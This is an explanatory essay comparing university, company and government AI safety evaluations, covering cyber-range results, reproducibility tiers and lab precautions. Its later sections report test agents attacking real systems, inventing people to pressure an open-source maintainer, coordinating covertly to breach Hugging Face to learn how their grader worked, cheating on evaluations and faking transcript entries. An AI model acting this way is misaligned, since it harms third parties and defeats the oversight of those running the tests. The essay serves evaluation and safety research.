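Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose a confidential panel for evidence that is too sensitive to publish. Their main concern is that companies and researchers declare models safe without letting anyone check the evidence. Their rules would also cover any paper that reports a test of weapons uplift, autonomous hacking, self-replication or strategic deception, whatever the result. Authors would list each safety claim and place its evidence in one of three tiers:

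| Tier | Who sees the evidence | What the authors may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Whatever the evidence ordinarily supports |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the team | Background only, and not that a model is safe to release |

The controlled tier would resolve much of the conflict over data release, because a team could withhold hazardous questions and still have somebody check them. The panel could also move evidence to the public tier if it found the secrecy unnecessary. The restricted tier is harsher, because a paper that depended mainly on evidence no panel could see would not qualify as an empirical safety study at NeurIPS. Vishwarupe and colleagues give live tests of weapons uplift as an example of such evidence. This rule is fair to readers, who should not have to accept a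 safety claim on trust, but it could exclude some of the most important studies from the conference.

A panel would still see the work only after the team had finished it. Stanford University has tried checking earlier. Researchers could not receive money from an AI grant programme until they had described their project's risks to society and agreed with a faculty panel on ways to reduce them. Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, report that 58% of the researchers they surveyed felt the process had influenced their project's design (95% interval 40% to 77%), and all were willing to use it again. These are self-reports from one university, but they are more direct evidence of changed plans than the checklist trial offers.

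Reviewers at that stage could persuade a team to use a harmless virus or an invented network, which is much easier than redacting a finished benchmark. Ordinary university ethics boards often don't fill this role because they focus on harm to research participants, and a benchmark may have none. The KaliBench team, for example, marked the checklist's question about ethics board approval as not applicable. But a panel that sees only a plan can't know that a model will be unexpectedly good at the task, so a project with alarming results would need a second review before the team posted a preprint. A grant programme can require this of the researchers it funds, but not of a team that pays for its own model access.

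## Where university findings agree and clash with company and government tests

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Earlier in the year, AgentCyberRange, a paper from Fudan University, had concluded that agents could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. Both findings can be right, because the two groups tested different models on different networks and gave the models very different amounts of time.

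### AISI's simulated networks

In AISI's simulated networks, called cyber ranges, an agent has to chain several break-ins together to reach a goal. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login, and has to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems.

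| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | |

The run counts come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), which adds that an unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The times and costs come from Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, which also lists the test's conditions. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The machines ran automatic protection software, but no human or AI responded to alarms. A fault in the range's router also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

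These conditions make it hard to apply the result to a real company, whose security staff would have 15 hours or more to notice the intruder. The conditions don't explain why both Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, since all three presumably had the same advantages.

The best agent in AgentCyberRange averaged 31.7% on the networks without hints, with a two-hour limit. That limit would have ended the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy about 13% of the way through. Some of the Fudan networks also had an AI defender. The models in AISI's test had the advantages of a later date, a larger budget and no defenders. Nobody has published a run of the same model on both tests, so it is impossible to say how much each factor contributed.

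AISI itself found in a 2026 study that raising the cap on computing changes both the measured ability of agents and the apparent speed of progress. Its February estimate of that speed assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times as many.

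### Different results for the same models

AISI found GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview similarly capable at cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, but Mythos Preview was far ahead on the university-led ExploitBench. The choice of tasks probably explains most of the disagreement. ExploitBench tests one difficult skill, building attacks on a browser engine, while AISI's tests on simulated networks also require planning and moving between machines.

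Small samples also make the results hard to compare. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview each completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The newer version may well have been better, since it also completed an industrial range that no earlier model had passed. If a paper names only "Claude Mythos Preview", readers can't tell which version was tested.

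Access matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 9.4% on Cybench mostly because it refused tasks. On Zero Energy, it failed every time even though AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, so that result is better evidence of its ability.

Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% to 63% on its easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on its hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". AISI and Irregular therefore agree that GPT-6 Astra is a large advance. Irregular's results are also a reason not to conclude from Zero Energy that the model can break into anything.

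OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. According to OpenAI, a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Tests on simulated networks alone cannot show that a model can do this.

On two other questions, government and academic findings largely agree:

- **Cheating:** AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, as the Princeton team and CAISI had found in some of theirs.
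- **Open-weight models:** AISI estimated in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The survey by Lbath and colleagues, who work at a US government institute and two universities, put the delay at about eight months. The two groups used different tests, so the small difference is unsurprising.

Lbath and colleagues give several reasons why published claims about AI hacking are hard to compare. One report may count any suspicious code a system flags, while another counts only repairs that a maintainer accepted. Claims also differ in how much of the work people did, and they often come from the system's developer. In their survey, Lbath and colleagues therefore label each claim with who can use the system and how strong the evidence is. Evaluators could also report the date, model version, budget and active safeguards,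 which would settle many apparent disagreements.

### Biology and autonomy

Biology has far fewer matching results. The clearest is on leaving hazardous material out of a model's training data. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and found that it worked, though the effect may not last if someone trains the model further. That fits what Bloomfield and colleagues reported about the genome model Evo 2.

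Results on uplift are less consistent. Anthropic reported notable uplift in its own trials, but Active Site found no clear effect in the laboratory. Differences in the tasks may partly explain the disagreement.

Other figures measure different things, even though they look comparable. Gray Swan's 2.9% score for GPT-6.2 Astra on biological misuse is the chance that one attempt to get around its safeguards succeeds, so a model with that score could still know more virology than most virologists.

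On autonomy, the findings differ most over self-replication. Fudan reported far more success than OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it had supplied the machine and the login details. AISI and METR agree more closely about the length of tasks that agents can complete. In February, AISI estimated that this length doubled every 4.7 months in cybersecurity, down from eight months in its November 2025 estimate. METR, using mainly software tasks, has also found faster growth.

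Testers also disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its instructions. Gooding points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI described the model as respecting task boundaries. But AISI found that in simulations it was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to make unauthorised attacks on software that other people depend on. Gray Swan later found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks, but this doesn't refute AISI's finding because Gray Swan tested a newer model in easier circumstances.

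### What better-resourced evaluators can do

Twelve runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000 in computing, which many university groups could afford. They would have much more trouble getting the model without its safeguards or building the network. AISI designed the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

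Government evaluators can also test models before release and keep sensitive results inside secure facilities. AISI argues that state bodies are uniquely able to use national security information in their tests. An evaluator with classified knowledge of how attackers work could choose more realistic tasks than a university can. Outsiders would have to trust that choice because they could not see the reasons for it.

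AISI's early access to models is not guaranteed. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. The US framework for testing models' hacking ability is also voluntary, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. Governments have better access than universities mainly because companies choose to give it to them.

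### When agents under test attacked real systems

AISI's most serious incident happened during a routine hacking evaluation in July 2026. The agents had internet access to download tools, and AISI had switched off the companies' filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

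In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The counts imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

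AISI identified several causes. The agents were persistent, the task was hard, and AISI had not told them how they could use the internet. Faulty instructions in some runs also led agents to believe that they could not solve the task without going outside the permitted area, although some agents with correct instructions did the same. AISI also had no system for monitoring the runs in real time, so its security staff did not notice the activity, which began on 25 July, until 28 July. They then contained it within about an hour. AISI is still unsure whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people.

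AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed its test design, and could resume most of the work. It also planned an outside review by METR.

In a separate incident at Irregular, staff gave a fictional target a name that matched a real website's address, and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. OpenAI reports that one of its models, which had been told it had no internet access, broke into the real site. The model apparently mistook the site for part of the exercise. When OpenAI published its account in August, Irregular had found no damage beyond the site's own data. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company normally checks such names but missed this one.

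### The breach of Hugging Face

The largest incident began in early July, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the university-led test of how well AI can build software attacks. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through an internal system they all used. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

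Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because ExploitGym includes some flaws that nobody can exploit. They had worked out how to generate the flags without completing the tasks, but believed that the grader would check their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on the transcript check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

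The agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and moved further into its systems until the company cut off their access on 13 July. METR did not assess the full extent of the damage, because it had agreed with OpenAI to leave that question out. OpenAI's own systems remained compromised after 13 July. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it monitors agents' entire runs, including their written reasoning, and requires an alignment evaluation before employees can use a model.

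OpenAI invited the outside investigators for two days, then asked them back twice to examine more data. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free model access. They could freely describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. METR also says that while drafting the report, it considered whether criticism would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future.

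That admission shows how much an invited investigator depends on the company's goodwill. The agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or whether the planned fixes were adequate. The law did not fill these gaps either. Goyal and colleagues note that reporting the breach was not mandatory, because California's law covers only narrowly defined incidents outside evaluations.

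### What this means for university laboratories

A university group that runs hacking agents faces some of the same risks, often with fewer people to watch for trouble. Even at AISI, which has a dedicated security team, the agents were active for three days before anyone noticed. When a laboratory uses an open-weight model, no company monitors the traffic, so the laboratory's own precautions may be the only ones.

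Impossible or faulty tasks contributed to both the AISI and Hugging Face incidents. The usual reason to check that every task has a legitimate solution is to get accurate scores, but the check now looks like a safety measure as well. ExploitGym's designers can't easily confirm this for every flaw, so groups that use it need to plan for agents that look for another way to pass.

Transcripts have also become less trustworthy as evidence. METR found that agents had faked commands or results in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The fakes were small tests, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more convincing ones. Researchers who rely on transcripts to detect cheating should keep a separate record that the agent cannot change.

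*Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian government's November 2026 guidance, advises testers to give agents as few permissions as possible, use login details that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. Universities can afford most of this. Changing ethics review may be harder, because ethics boards concentrate on people who take part in a study, and the volunteer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had not agreed to take part in one.

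### What universities add

Unlike invited evaluators, university researchers can choose their own questions and publish their results without the company's permission, and many release their tasks and graders. Few outsiders could rebuild Zero Energy from a description.

Companies and governments also use university tests. CAISI has used ExploitBench to assess a Chinese model, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. The same model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months, according to noze.it's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*. The original stopped being useful for ranking the best models within months of its release. Academic tests will stay useful to other evaluators only if someone keeps adding new software flaws to them.
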